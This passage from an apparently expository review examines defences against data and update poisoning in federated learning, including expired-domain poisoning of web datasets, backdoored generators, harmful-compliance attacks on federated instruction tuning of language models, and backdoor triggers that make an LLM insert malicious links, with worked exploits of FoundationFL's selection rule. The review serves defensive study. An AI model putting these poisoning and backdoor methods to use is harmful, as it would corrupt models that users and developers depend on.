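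| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | Share on expired domains | Share an attacker could control for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | at least 0.17% |
| Conceptual Captions (CC-3M) | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
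| OBELISC | 2023 | 353 | 0.09% | at least 0.01% |

Older datasets tend to be more exposed, but new ones can be too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, so some of its domains had already expired by the day it was released. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, or about 41,000.

That is far more than an attack needs. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images, about one in 400,000, in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The model misclassified a chosen image as the attacker intended in 60% of trials. To see whether people still downloaded these datasets, they bought several expired domains and logged the requests. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also searched two of the datasets for signs of a real attack and found none.

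A small trusted set is less exposed than these figures suggest. If an attacker controls 0.01% of LAION-400M, a random sample of 100 images has a 1% chance of including a poisoned one, and a sample of 1,000 has a 10% chance. If the attacker has $1,000 to spend, those chances rise to at least 5% and 39%. An attacker can also choose domains by the captions of the images they host, which would concentrate the poison in a single rare class.

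The developer can easily guard against this, though. The problem arises because the full datasets are too large, or legally too awkward, to distribute as files, but a thousand images are easy to store and a person can inspect them one by one. If the developer keeps the inspected copies and never downloads them again, a later change of ownership has no effect. Inspection still won't catch subtle poison. An attacker could serve an image that fits its caption and carries a faint trigger, the kind that annotators in the study by Zeng and colleagues mostly missed.

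Carlini and colleagues also describe an attack that targets the moment of copying, which keeping a copy does not prevent. Developers who want Wikipedia's text normally use its official snapshots, which are started on the 1st and 20th of each month. Making one takes nearly a day, and the software goes through the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can estimate when it will reach a given article and edit it just before. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but the snapshot keeps the false version permanently. Carlini and colleagues suggest copying articles in random order, or holding back recent edits long enough for trusted moderators to reverse malicious ones. With the delay, the dataset's integrity depends on how quickly and reliably those moderators work.

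### What hashes, signatures and custody records establish

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and it changes if even one pixel of an image changes. If the maintainer of a dataset publishes hashes of the images, anyone who downloads the images later can detect replacements. Carlini and colleagues recommended this to the maintainers of the ten datasets they first studied, and six adopted it. The researchers also supplied a patch that added the check to the most popular download tool. Three large datasets that appeared after their paper had no hashes.

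A hash can reveal changes only to the data it was computed from, and only if someone checks it. One LAION release included hashes of the image URLs and captions, but these would not reveal that an image had been replaced. PubFig and FaceScrub, two collections of face images, provided hashes of the images themselves, but nearly all third-party download tools for them did not check the hashes.

Strict checking can also discard harmless images. When Carlini and colleagues downloaded LAION-400M again about nine months after its release, about 183 million of its 408 million images had changed. They inspected a few thousand of the affected domains and found no sign of malice. Websites routinely resize and re-encode images. A developer who rejected every changed file would lose about 45% of the dataset, and the remaining images might overrepresent websites that rarely change. Perceptual hashes,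 which tolerate small alterations, would keep more of the images, but an attacker can design a different image with the same perceptual hash.

A digital signature adds evidence about who approved the data. The signer uses a secret key to sign the hash, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key approved exactly those files. A custody record lists everyone who received or changed the data over time.

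None of these methods shows that the data were clean to begin with. If an employee mislabels two of 100 root examples and then signs the set, the signature is valid, and any later change to those labels, including a correction, will invalidate it. A signature also cannot show that the examples represent the clients or that they would reveal a backdoor. These methods can show that the data have not changed since a certain moment, so their value depends on what someone checked before then.

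Custody records and hashes have uses beyond detecting changes. If a supplier turns out to be unreliable, a custody record shows which examples to remove. If a server publishes the hash of its root dataset before training, an auditor who later receives the data can confirm that the server did not swap examples during training to favour particular clients, which is partial evidence of independence.

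### Generated examples

A server can also use examples from a generative model. Google has done this for Gboard, to improve and evaluate models rather than to detect attackers. *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) describes prompts that ask a large language model to turn web articles into phone conversations, or to invent messages to family members. The developers never access users' text, and they can inspect the generated text before using it. In one test, a small model that first trained on generated text was 22.8% more accurate, in relative terms, at predicting the next word than one that had trained on ordinary web text. But Xu and Zhang report that training on real users' data was still critical, because public text and developers' knowledge miss some characteristics of what people type.

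In *Synthesizing and Adapting Error Correction Data for Mobile Large Language Model Applications*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to create examples for a feature that corrects mistakes. The model added grammatical errors to clean sentences and then tried to correct them. The researchers kept an example only if the correction matched the original sentence exactly, which removed about 40% of the examples. This is a useful check on the labels, but it isn't independent, because the same model made and corrected the errors and a related model judged the results. A blind spot that both models share could go unnoticed.

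Google's earlier validation data for this feature, which it had made by adding simulated typing errors to web text, did not reliably predict how well models would do with users. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave each validation sentence a weight:

*w* = 0.01 + 1.99 · σ(40.64 *S_f* − 30.44 *S_p* − 1.59)

Here *S_p* is the average log-likelihood that a small model trained on public text assigns to the words of the sentence, and *S_f* is the same measure after that model has also learned from users by federated learning. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Sentences that are more like what users type get more weight, and the weight rises abruptly. If *S_p* is −4, for example, raising *S_f* from −3.0 to −2.9 raises the weight from 0.30 to 1.82.

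The constants were chosen to make the weighted scores of ten models match the results of live tests. For those ten, the weighting reduced the squared error of the predictions by 21%. The error fell by an average of 41% for five other models, but errors varied so much between models that this reduction could be due to chance.

If a server used such data to defend against attackers, malicious clients could influence the data by which it judges them. The clients' updates shape *S_f*, and the weighting by *S_f* determines which validation sentences count. Google trains the small model with differential privacy, which limits how much any one user can change it. That should also limit poisoning by a few clients, but many clients acting together could still have an effect.

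### GuardFed and data generated from a small sample

In *GuardFed*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) use generated data directly for defence. Unlike Cao and colleagues, they doubt that a single server can usually collect enough trusted data. In their experiments, the server holds 1% of the real training data and generates another 4% from it. The tasks use tables of personal records to predict, for example, whether a defendant will reoffend.

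The generator is a Gaussian copula. It works as follows:

1. Convert each column of the table to a bell-shaped scale according to the rank of each value.
2. Measure the correlations between the converted columns.
3. Draw new records with the same correlations.
4. Convert them back, so that each column has the same spread of values as in the original sample.

The server trains a reference model on these data and scores each client by

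trust = max(0, *c*) · exp(−τ*F*)

where *c* is the cosine between the client's update and the reference, as in FLTrust. *F* measures unfairness: among people whose correct answer is yes, it is the difference between two groups in how often the client's model gives that answer. The constant τ sets how much unfairness matters. With τ = 5, a client with a cosine of 0.6 and a 20-point difference between groups has a trust score of 0.22. GuardFed averages the updates of all clients above a threshold and ignores the rest.

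Li and colleagues tested an attack in which some clients swapped each person's recorded group and others distorted their updates. On the reoffending data, with records spread unevenly across clients, GuardFed reached 65.8% accuracy with a between-group difference of 0.055, while FLTrust reached 63.2% with a difference of 0.217. GuardFed also improved as the server's data grew from 1% to 10% of the full dataset. But they did not compare generated records with the same number of real ones, so the results do not show how well generated records can replace real ones.

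A copula cannot produce a category that is missing from the original sample, and poisoned records in that sample would affect everything it generates. It can also lose the link between a record and its label. For example, suppose the correct label is yes exactly when two yes-or-no features differ, and all four combinations of those features are equally common. Neither feature alone correlates with the label, so the generated labels will be unrelated to the features.

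Generating more records can also make a small sample look more reliable than it is. Suppose the server's real data include 15 people from one group whose correct answer is yes. If a model answers yes for about half of such people, its measured rate has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. If generated records bring the total to 75, the calculated error falls to about 6 points, although they add no new information about the group.

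### When the generator is the attacker's

A generated dataset is also only as trustworthy as the model that made it. Li, Wu and Wang (2023), in *Unveiling Backdoor Risks Brought by Foundation Models in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, studied systems in which clients with different kinds of models learn from a shared set of generated examples. They showed that a backdoored generator can pass its backdoor to the clients' models through those examples, even if the attacker controls no client and takes no part in training. A defence that looks for unusual clients is poorly suited to this attack because all the clients behave honestly.

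The same would probably apply to a root dataset produced by a backdoored generator. The reference update would point partly towards the backdoor, and FLTrust would give more weight to any client update that did too. A developer could reduce the risk by using several unrelated generators, though these might have been trained on the same poisoned web pages.

Some servers use generated data to repair a model after training instead of screening updates during training. *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning of Large Language Models* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack in which malicious clients train a shared language model on harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The attack reduced the share of harmful requests that the model handled safely by up to 70 percentage points, and existing defences recovered at most 4. In the paper's defence,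 the server automatically generates safety examples and trains the finished model on them, which recovered up to 69 points.

This approach does not require judging which clients are honest, but it does require examples that cover the harm in question. Harmful compliance is a visible fault that a developer can anticipate, but a backdoor with an unknown trigger might survive because no generated example contains the trigger.

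### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance has focused mostly on integrity. In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and several partner agencies published *AI Data Security*. It recommends that developers use reliable sources, track provenance, verify hashes and sign data digitally, and it discusses Carlini and colleagues' two web attacks. The 2025 edition of the US standards agency NIST's report on attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, also recommends publishing and checking hashes. These measures would stop an outsider from replacing a root dataset, but a developer could follow all of them and still have a badly skewed dataset.

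The EU's AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used for hiring or credit decisions. Article 10 requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the system's purpose. Developers must also document where the data came from and check them for bias and gaps. The Act has no separate category for a root dataset, but one used to steer training would probably count as training or validation data.

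Article 10 sets no numerical limits, so a developer could not learn from it whether one poisoned image in 100 is acceptable, or whether a root dataset may have a bias probability of 0.4. Acceptable levels depend on the defence, as the very different tolerances of MW-Net and the frequency detector show.

### Does trusted data defeat the purpose of federated learning?

A server whose defence needs data like the clients' apparently has to either collect examples from clients, which federated learning was meant to avoid, or use a substitute and accept some skew. *Federated learning for mobile keyboard prediction* notes that users may be uncomfortable with companies storing their text, even when the companies clean it and restrict access.

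The main reply is that collecting a hundred examples from people who gave consent is a much smaller intrusion than collecting the text of millions of users. This is convincing for FLTrust in its original form, but less so for BR-DRAG, which used 3,000 root examples, or for a system that must cover many languages and refresh its data regularly. GuardFed raises a further difficulty because its server must know each person's race or sex to measure fairness, and these are among the details people may least want a server to hold.

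Staff-made and generated data avoid the problem by not using clients' data. This solution has limits, as with Gboard, where Google still needed signals from users to make its generated data representative.

Another reply is that federated learning was never perfectly private. Suliman and Leith (2022), in *Two Models are Better than One*, recovered words people had typed from the updates to Gboard's next-word model, and could largely reconstruct their order. Google has since strengthened its protection, and by July 2025, according to Xu and Zhang, all Gboard language models in use that had learned from users' data had been trained with differential privacy. In any case, leaks from updates are a reason to protect the updates better, and hardly justify collecting more data.

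The obvious way to protect updates is to combine them before the server sees them, and Perifanis and Pavlidis tested how much this helps. They recovered all the labels from a single client's update, computed in one training step on five sketches, but their reconstructed images looked like typical members of each class rather than the private drawings. When they had only the average over five or ten clients, their estimates of how many sketches had each label were less accurate (75%) than assuming that every label was equally common (80%).

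McMahan and Ramage describe a cryptographic version of this protection, secure aggregation, in which the server can decrypt only the average of hundreds or thousands of updates. FLTrust and Zeno can't work with only the average, because they score each update separately. They therefore require every client to reveal its individual update to the server or to another system that can compute the scores, which may reduce privacy more than the root dataset does.

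## Building the reference from the clients' own updates

If suitable data are so hard to collect, a server could try to build its reference from the updates that clients already send. Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues (2025) argue for this approach in *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* They consider validation data at the server unrealistic because the server can rarely know how the clients' data are distributed, and add that holding such data may conflict with privacy. *SecureAFL* (2026) also describes a trusted dataset that closely matches the clients' data as often unrealistic. The objection carries some weight coming from Minghong Fang, who earlier helped develop FLTrust.

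The experiments with skewed root datasets support the point about distributions. But a server without trusted data still has to trust something, which in these methods is usually a majority of the clients, the first few rounds of training, or earlier states of the model.

### How FoundationFL works

Fang and colleagues' method, FoundationFL, adds extra copies of one client's update to reduce the variation that gives attackers cover. In each round, the server

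1. finds the largest and smallest value that any client sent for each parameter, which gives two extreme vectors, *g*_max and *g*_min,
2. gives each client a score, the distance from its update to the nearer of the two extremes,
3. selects the update with the highest score,
4. adds *m* copies of it to the *n* updates from clients, and
5. applies the trimmed mean or the median to all *n* + *m* updates.

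In symbols, the score is

*s_i* = min(‖*g_i* − *g*_max‖, ‖*g_i* − *g*_min‖)

In most experiments, *m* was half of *n*. The server does not apply the selected update directly, because an update can be far from both extremes overall but still have extreme values for some parameters.

### Results under known attacks

Fang and colleagues tested FoundationFL on six datasets with 20 to 100 clients, 20% of them malicious. The table gives error rates under the attack designed for the trimmed mean, except for the first column of figures, which shows plain averaging without an attack.

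| Dataset | Plain averaging, no attack | Trimmed mean | Median | FoundationFL, trimmed mean | FoundationFL, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Clothing images | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Phone sensor data | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Purchases | 0.17 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Faces | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
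| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.22 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

The method also stopped a backdoor attack that used enlarged updates. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 96% of the time against the trimmed mean and the median, and 2% of the time against either version of FoundationFL. On the digits, the error rate stayed at or below 0.12 with 45% of clients malicious. At 50%, the attack designed for Krum raised it to 0.64 for the version using the trimmed mean and 0.27 for the one using the median. The number of copies the server added had to be between 10% and 60% of the number of clients. Fang and colleagues explain that too few copies don't offset the malicious updates, and too many can outweigh the honest ones.

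These are large improvements over the plain robust rules. They don't show that the copies can replace trusted data, because the comparison did not include FLTrust or any other method that keeps a dataset at the server. Most of the additional tests also used only MNIST, which *Decoding FL Defenses* calls intrinsically robust.

As evidence for their explanation, Fang and colleagues report that the copies reduced the variance of the updates from 3.39 to 0.41 in a test with the median. Adding many identical copies usually reduces the variance, whether or not the copied update is honest.

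### What happens if the server copies an attacker

To illustrate the risk, suppose the model has one parameter, five honest clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and two malicious clients send 3 and 5.

| Update | Distance to the smallest, 0.9 | Distance to the largest, 5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 4.1 | 0 |
| 1.0 (two clients) | 0.1 | 4.0 | 0.1 |
| 1.1 | 0.2 | 3.9 | 0.2 |
| 1.2 | 0.3 | 3.8 | 0.3 |
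| 3 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 0 | 0 |

The server selects the value 3. Adding three copies of it moves the median from 1.1 to 2.1. A trimmed mean that drops two values at each end moves from 1.1 to 2.05. The variance falls from 2.08 to 1.72, so the updates are more uniform, but the result is worse.

The client that sends 5 stretches the range, so that 3 appears to be in the middle and the honest updates near an extreme. The same trick works with any number of parameters if one client sends a very large value *M* for all of them and another sends *M*/2.

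The damage this does depends on the aggregation rule. Suppose there are 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and the server adds 50 copies of a malicious update. If all the malicious values are higher than the honest ones, they make up the top 70 of the 150 values for each parameter. The median is still an honest value, but it is at about the 94th percentile of the honest values, compared with the 63rd without the copies. If more than 25 clients are malicious, the median itself is a malicious value. The trimmed mean does worse, because dropping the 20 highest and 20 lowest values still leaves 50 malicious ones, which are 45% of the values averaged, however large they are.

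Fang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the aggregation rule and every client's update. They argue that the attacker still can't see the copies, because the server is secure. But the selection uses no secret or random number, so an attacker with that knowledge can repeat the server's calculation and find out which update the server will copy.

No published attack appears to target the selection step. Fang and colleagues tested two attacks that they call adaptive, but both come from work published in 2019, years before FoundationFL. In another of their experiments, the server applied only the selected update, and the error rate rose to 0.91 under the attack designed for Krum and under the backdoor attack with enlarged updates. The server must therefore have selected malicious updates at least some of the time. The full method kept the error rate at or below 0.07 under both attacks.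 Since 50 copies of a greatly enlarged update would have ruined the trimmed mean, the server probably selected such updates rarely, if at all, when it ran the full method.

It is also unclear whether the experiments used the published rule. Fang and colleagues write that a higher score means an update is more likely to be malicious, yet their formula selects the highest score. In one test, 20 clients sent large random noise. A noisy update should be about 11% farther from each extreme than an honest one, so a server using the formula should have selected noise. Yet the model trained only on selected updates had an error rate of 0.08, the same as without an attack. The code may have selected the lowest score instead. That version would be even easier to exploit, because a single client could send a very large value for every parameter, match *g*_max exactly and get a score of zero.

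### The proof assumes the missing dataset

Fang and colleagues prove that training with FoundationFL converges to a good model, but their proof assumes that the server computes the synthetic updates from a clean dataset with the same distribution as the clients' data. They describe this as an assumption for the theory only, but FoundationFL is meant to work without such a dataset.

The assumption changes how many attackers the theorem allows. Its main condition is that *f*/(*n* + *m*) be below one half, where *f* is the number of malicious clients, *n* the total number of clients and *m* the number of synthetic updates. Every synthetic update therefore counts as honest. With 100 clients and 50 synthetic updates, the version for the trimmed mean would allow up to 74 malicious clients. That limit makes sense if the server contributes 50 honest updates of its own. In the experiments, where the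 server had only copies of the clients' updates, the method failed at 50 malicious clients.

The threat model is more modest and assumes that most clients are honest. Without that assumption, the method could not tell a false majority from a true one, as described earlier. Even an honest majority may not be enough. If attackers can control the selection, the copies would make the server less robust, because the median with 50 copies fails once more than a quarter of the clients are malicious, while the ordinary median tolerates almost half.

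### FedTruth and weighting by distance

Ebron, Zhang and Yang, in *Identifying the Truth of Global Model*, also reject root datasets as impractical. Their method, FedTruth, does not select a single client. It looks for a weighted average of all updates in which those far from the average count less. The server starts with a plain average *y* and then repeats three steps until *y* stops changing, which took 5 to 40 repetitions in the experiments:

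1. Measure the distance *d_i* from each update to *y*.
2. Compute each client's share of the total distance, *p_i* = *d_i* / Σ *d_j*, and give the client a weight proportional to *h*(*p_i*), where *h* is a decreasing function.
3. Replace *y* with the new weighted average.

Ebron and colleagues suggest 1/*p* or −log *p* for *h*. The choice matters more than they indicate. With the seven updates from the FoundationFL example, 1/*p* gives 1.1 and −log *p* gives about 1.34, while the honest clients' average is 1.04. With Euclidean distance, 1/*p* turns the procedure into a standard way of finding the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all updates. An attacker must control at least half the clients to move that point arbitrarily far.

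The logarithm does not provide this protection. If five honest clients send 0 and two malicious ones send *M*, FedTruth settles at about 0.11*M*, however large *M* is. This contradicts the paper's theorem, which states that for both functions, if fewer than half the clients are malicious, the result differs from the honest average by at most the largest distance between two honest updates. That distance is zero in this example. The proof wrongly replaces the largest distance between an honest update and any other update with the largest distance between two honest updates.

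In the experiments, the server chose ten clients per round. When malicious clients multiplied their updates by ten, FedTruth withstood three attackers. With four, it learned more slowly but still reached 80% accuracy on handwritten digits after 100 rounds. FLTrust and Krum were unaffected in the same test.

Trusted data helped most clearly when the clients' data were very uneven. With three attackers and 95% of each client's examples from one class, FedTruth's accuracy fell, and only FLTrust did better. Ebron and colleagues explain that some honest clients' updates were so poor that they spoiled the estimate. But FLTrust did worse than FedTruth against a backdoor attack that used unusual handwritten digits, letting through about 20% of the targeted images compared with less than 10%.

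### References from past rounds

Another option is to compare updates with what happened earlier in training. *Centered clipping*, which *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) introduced, is the rule that clips updates around a running guess and that held up well when attackers copied an honest client. The guess *v* is usually the combined update from the previous round. The server computes

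*v*′ = *v* + (1/*n*) Σ (*g_i* − *v*) · min(1, τ / ‖*g_i* − *v*‖)

so each client can move the guess by at most τ/*n*. Take the same seven updates, with τ = 0.5. If the guess starts at 1.0, the result is 1.17, which is close to the honest average. If earlier attacks have moved the guess to 4, the result is 3.64. One step is enough when the starting point is good, as the original work proves, but recovery from a bad one is slow.

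Attackers can also stay inside the clipping radius τ. *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025) gives a case in which the honest clients all send 0 and the malicious ones send τ/2. The server clips nothing, so the aggregate is τ/2 times the malicious share of clients. With two attackers among seven clients and τ = 0.5, the error is only 0.07, but it can grow large over many rounds if the attackers always push in the same direction, as they did in the attack that defeated FLTrust.

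*Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) turned this kind of weakness into a practical attack. Centered clipping works well against attackers who place their updates close to the honest ones, but attackers can instead estimate the previous combined update from the last change in the shared model and place their updates relative to that. Because clipping depends only on an update's distance from the reference, they can also choose the most harmful direction. As a defence, the paper proposes dividing clients into small groups and varying the reference point from group to group, with some randomness to make it harder to predict.

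A server can also compare each client with its own past behaviour. *FedRecover* (2022) describes a detector that predicts a client's next update from its earlier ones and flags the client if its updates repeatedly differ from the predictions. In the version that *FedSECA* (2024) tested, the server averages each client's prediction errors over ten rounds. If the clients fall into distinct groups, the server divides them in two and keeps the group with smaller errors. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) instead tracks each client's loss and looks for sudden jumps or long periods without progress.

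These checks measure how consistent a client is, and a dishonest client can be consistent. A client that has labelled every horse as a deer since the first round may be as predictable as an honest client, and more predictable than one whose data change. *Long-Short History of Gradients is All You Need* (2022) reports that a method based on clients' past gradients lost only about 1% accuracy with 47.5% of clients malicious. This result is impressive, but most of the clients were still honest.

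SafeFL, from *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025), builds a synthetic dataset from the sequence of earlier shared models and uses it to test the clients' models. The server needs no real examples, but the synthetic ones can reflect only what the model has learned from clients so far. If attackers were active early on, their influence may carry over into the test data. In that paper's experiments, SafeFL detected malicious clients well, including under LIE, an attack that makes small changes to honest-looking updates. In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026), a defence of the same name failed under LIE, with accuracy of about 57% when 40% of clients were malicious.

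### GShield's safe rounds

Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2025) state in *GShield* that their defence needs no clean auxiliary data. But it learns what normal updates look like during the first 5, 10 or 15 rounds, and they assume those rounds are free of attackers.

In each of these safe rounds, the server compares the clients' gradients for the last layer of the model by cosine similarity, divides the clients into two clusters and treats the larger, denser one as normal. It records the average similarity μ and the standard deviation σ within that cluster, and averages both over the safe rounds. Afterwards, it accepts a client with similarity *s* only if

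|*s* − μ| / σ ≤ *z*

where *z* is a fixed threshold. For example, if μ is 0.6, σ is 0.1 and *z* is 2, the server accepts similarities from 0.4 to 0.8.

Sameera and colleagues tested GShield with 50 clients against attackers who relabelled one class as another. The table shows the share of that class that the final model still recognised with 25% malicious clients and five safe rounds.

| Dataset | GShield | Best of four other defences |
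|---|---|---|
| Darknet traffic | 76.8% | 0.2% |
| Network intrusions | 83.7% | 59.9% |
| Clothing images | 92.3% | 88.8% |
| Handwritten digits | 97.9% | 87.3% |

The other defences were Krum, the trimmed mean, the median and FLAME, which combines clustering with clipping and added noise. All of them got the same attack-free start, but only GShield used it to learn a baseline.

Attackers joined only after the safe rounds, so the assumption held in every test. In the image experiments, the first 15 of 50 rounds were safe. The experiments did not test attackers who take part from the beginning. A minority of attackers might end up in the smaller cluster and do little harm, but attackers in the larger one would help define what the server treats as normal.

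GShield therefore relies on a trusted period instead of a trusted dataset, which raises similar questions. A company might keep attackers out of the early rounds by starting with its employees' phones, but those phones may not represent later users. The baseline can also go out of date. Honest updates tend to agree less late in training, so a range learned in the first five rounds may exclude honest clients later. A longer safe period did not help with the darknet data and 25% malicious clients, where going from 5 to 15 safe rounds lowered the recognised share from 76.8% to 62.3%.

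### When every client holds some poison

All the methods so far treat clients as either honest or malicious. *ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies a case where honest clients hold poisoned data. Several organisations jointly fine-tune a language model on questions and answers they have collected from users or bought from suppliers, and malicious users have planted poisoned examples in every organisation's data. Although all the organisations follow the protocol, each update carries some of the backdoor, and the median of the updates therefore carries some of it too.

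In the main experiments, 25 clients each held data that were 10% poisoned. The poisoned questions contained a trigger, and the answers ended with an invitation to click on a malicious link. These are some of the attack success rates:

| Question set and trigger | No defence | Median | FoundationFL | ProtegoFed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA, inserted word | 98.1% | 97.3% | 89.7% | 0% |
| WebQA, inserted sentence | 95.4% | 95.5% | 56.0% | 0% |
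| FreebaseQA, inserted sentence | 94.3% | 94.3% | 15.3% | 0% |
| CoQA, inserted word | 99.0% | 99.8% | 98.8% | 0% |

FoundationFL sometimes helped a good deal, but the attack still succeeded at least 89% of the time in 9 of the 16 combinations of question set and trigger. No client was malicious, and the setting breaks FoundationFL's basic assumption that most updates are clean, so these results don't test its selection step.

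ProtegoFed looks for poisoned examples before training starts, and the clients do most of the work:

1. Each client computes a gradient for every one of its examples, using a small part of the model, and converts it into frequencies, much as image compression does.
2. The client clusters its examples by these frequencies and sends the server the average of the largest cluster.
3. The server clusters the averages it receives, takes the average of the largest group as the global reference, and sends this to every client.
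4. Each client adds the reference to its own examples as an extra point, clusters them again, and trains only on the examples in the same cluster as the reference.

The exchange with the server matters because a single client may have too few examples to find a clear pattern. When Zhao and colleagues had each of ten clients run an existing detector alone, it found only 49% of the poisoned examples in one test, and the backdoor still worked 86% of the time. With the shared reference, ProtegoFed found 92% to 100% of the poisoned examples and reduced the attack success rate to zero in all 16 combinations. In the hardest case, about a quarter of the examples it removed were clean.

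ProtegoFed applies the majority assumption to examples instead of clients. Clean examples must still outnumber poisoned ones overall, although they may be the minority at some clients. If the largest cluster is poisoned at most clients, the global reference will represent the poisoned data, and clients will discard their clean data.

It also requires the clients to compute and report their averages honestly. Zhao and colleagues recommend combining it with a separate defence against malicious clients, which again assumes that most clients are honest. The poisoned examples must also have gradients that resemble one another and differ from those of clean examples. All four attacks in the experiments used the same malicious answer for every trigger, which probably made the poisoned examples easier to group. An attack with varied answers would be a harder test.

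## Letting clients do the validation

Clients hold labelled examples from the people or places the model should serve, and these are more useful for checking the model than the clients' updates are. Several defences replace the server's validation set with tests that clients run on their own data. The server then collects no examples, and the tests stay current as the clients' data change, but some of the clients running the tests may be attackers.

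### BaFFLe: a vote on each new model

In Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020), in *BaFFLe*, clients judge the new shared model and not each other's updates. Nobody has to see an individual update, so BaFFLe works with secure aggregation, unlike FLTrust. In each round:

1. The server combines the clients' updates by plain averaging.
2. It picks ten clients at random as validators and sends them the new model and the last 21 accepted ones.
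3. For each class, a validator measures two kinds of error on its own data: examples of the class that the model gets wrong, and other examples that the model wrongly assigns to the class.
4. The validator computes how much each error rate changed from the previous model to the new one. With ten classes, this gives 20 numbers. It computes the same 20 numbers for each earlier pair of consecutive models.
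5. It votes to reject if the latest change is unusually far from the most similar earlier changes.
6. If at least *q* validators vote to reject, the server discards the round and keeps the previous model. The default *q* is 5.

Each validator compares the model's current performance with its past performance, so a client whose data the model has always handled badly has no reason to reject every round.

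Andreina and colleagues tested BaFFLe with 100 clients on CIFAR-10. A single malicious client sent an enlarged update to make the model classify cars in front of striped backgrounds as birds. No validator had such pictures. The vote caught every backdoored model and wrongly rejected 2% to 3% of the clean ones. When the server ran the same test alone on its own data, it also caught every backdoor but wrongly rejected 11% to 19% of clean models.

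The clients' data were also harder for an attacker to anticipate than the server's. When the attacker tuned its update to pass the test on its own examples, the clients' vote missed at most 11% of the backdoors, while the server alone missed up to 33%.

### Ten validators, three of them lying

The experiments had no lying validators, but the effect of lies on the vote is easy to work out. Suppose the threshold is five and three of the ten validators are malicious, accepting bad models and rejecting good ones.

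| New model | Rejections from the liars | Rejections needed from the seven honest validators | When the vote goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0 | 5 | Three or more honest validators miss the problem |
| Good | 3 | 2 | Two or more honest validators raise a false alarm |

The liars can't block a good model by themselves, but they make it much more likely that honest validators' mistakes will. If each honest validator independently has a 10% chance of rejecting a good model, the server discards 15% of good rounds. With ten honest validators, it would discard 0.2%. If each honest validator spots a bad model 90% of the time, the validators vote it down 97% of the time. If each spots it only 70% of the time, they vote it down 65% of the time.

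Andreina and colleagues estimate that BaFFLe can tolerate about three lying validators even if half of the honest ones misjudge a backdoored model, the worst case in their tests. This does not hold if rejecting a model takes five votes, because only three or four of the seven honest validators would vote against the backdoored model. A threshold of four votes might work, but then the three liars could block a good model if one honest validator raised a false alarm.

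The number of malicious validators also varies from round to round. If 30% of a large population of clients are malicious, a random panel of ten includes five or more of them 15% of the time, and they can then block any model. Larger panels reduce this risk. With 100 validators and a threshold of 50, the chance that malicious clients reach the threshold is about 0.002%. *DICE* (2026), a design for training without a central server, includes a proof that a suitable committee size and threshold can make the chance of adopting a poisoned result as small as desired. Larger panels do not help if honest validators all make the same mistake.

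### FLShield: class-by-class reports on blended models

Attackers can also exploit BaFFLe without lying. *FLShield* (Kabir, Song and colleagues, 2023) points out that if every round contains a poisoned update, a defence that only accepts or rejects whole rounds may never make progress. In BaFFLe's CIFAR-10 setting, the server draws ten contributors from 100 clients, so ten malicious clients could spoil about two-thirds of the rounds.

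Testing individual updates would avoid this, but validators might use them to reconstruct other clients' training data. FLShield's validators therefore test blends of several updates. In one version, the server groups similar updates and averages each group. In the other, it makes one blend per client, with a quarter of the weight on that client's update and the rest on others that point in a similar direction. Then:

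1. Each validator reports, for every blend and every class, how far the loss falls compared with the current model.
2. The server discards validators whose reports are outliers.
3. It averages the remaining reports for each class and scores each blend by its worst class.
4. It keeps the better half of the blends, limits the length of the individual updates behind them, and averages those updates.

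The worst class matters because relabelling one class mostly harms the model's performance on that class. When Kabir and colleagues used the average over classes instead of the worst class, the model recognised 73.0% of the attacked class, down from 83.6%.

They tested FLShield with 40% of clients malicious, and with up to 45% on clothing images. These are attack success rates at 40%:

| Data and attack | Plain averaging | FLTrust | FLShield, groups | FLShield, one blend per client |
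|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing images, one class relabelled | 36.0% | 21.0% | 5.4% | 6.4% |
| CIFAR-10, one class relabelled | 42.1% | 35.3% | 5.3% | 6.1% |
| Loan records, one class relabelled | 52.1% | 7.2% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Clothing images, backdoor | 56.2% | 6.5% | 3.3% | 5.1% |
| CIFAR-10, backdoor | 66.3% | 20.2% | 1.7% | 1.7% |

On CIFAR-10, removing every malicious update would have left rates of 4.5% and 2.8%, so FLShield came close to a perfect filter.

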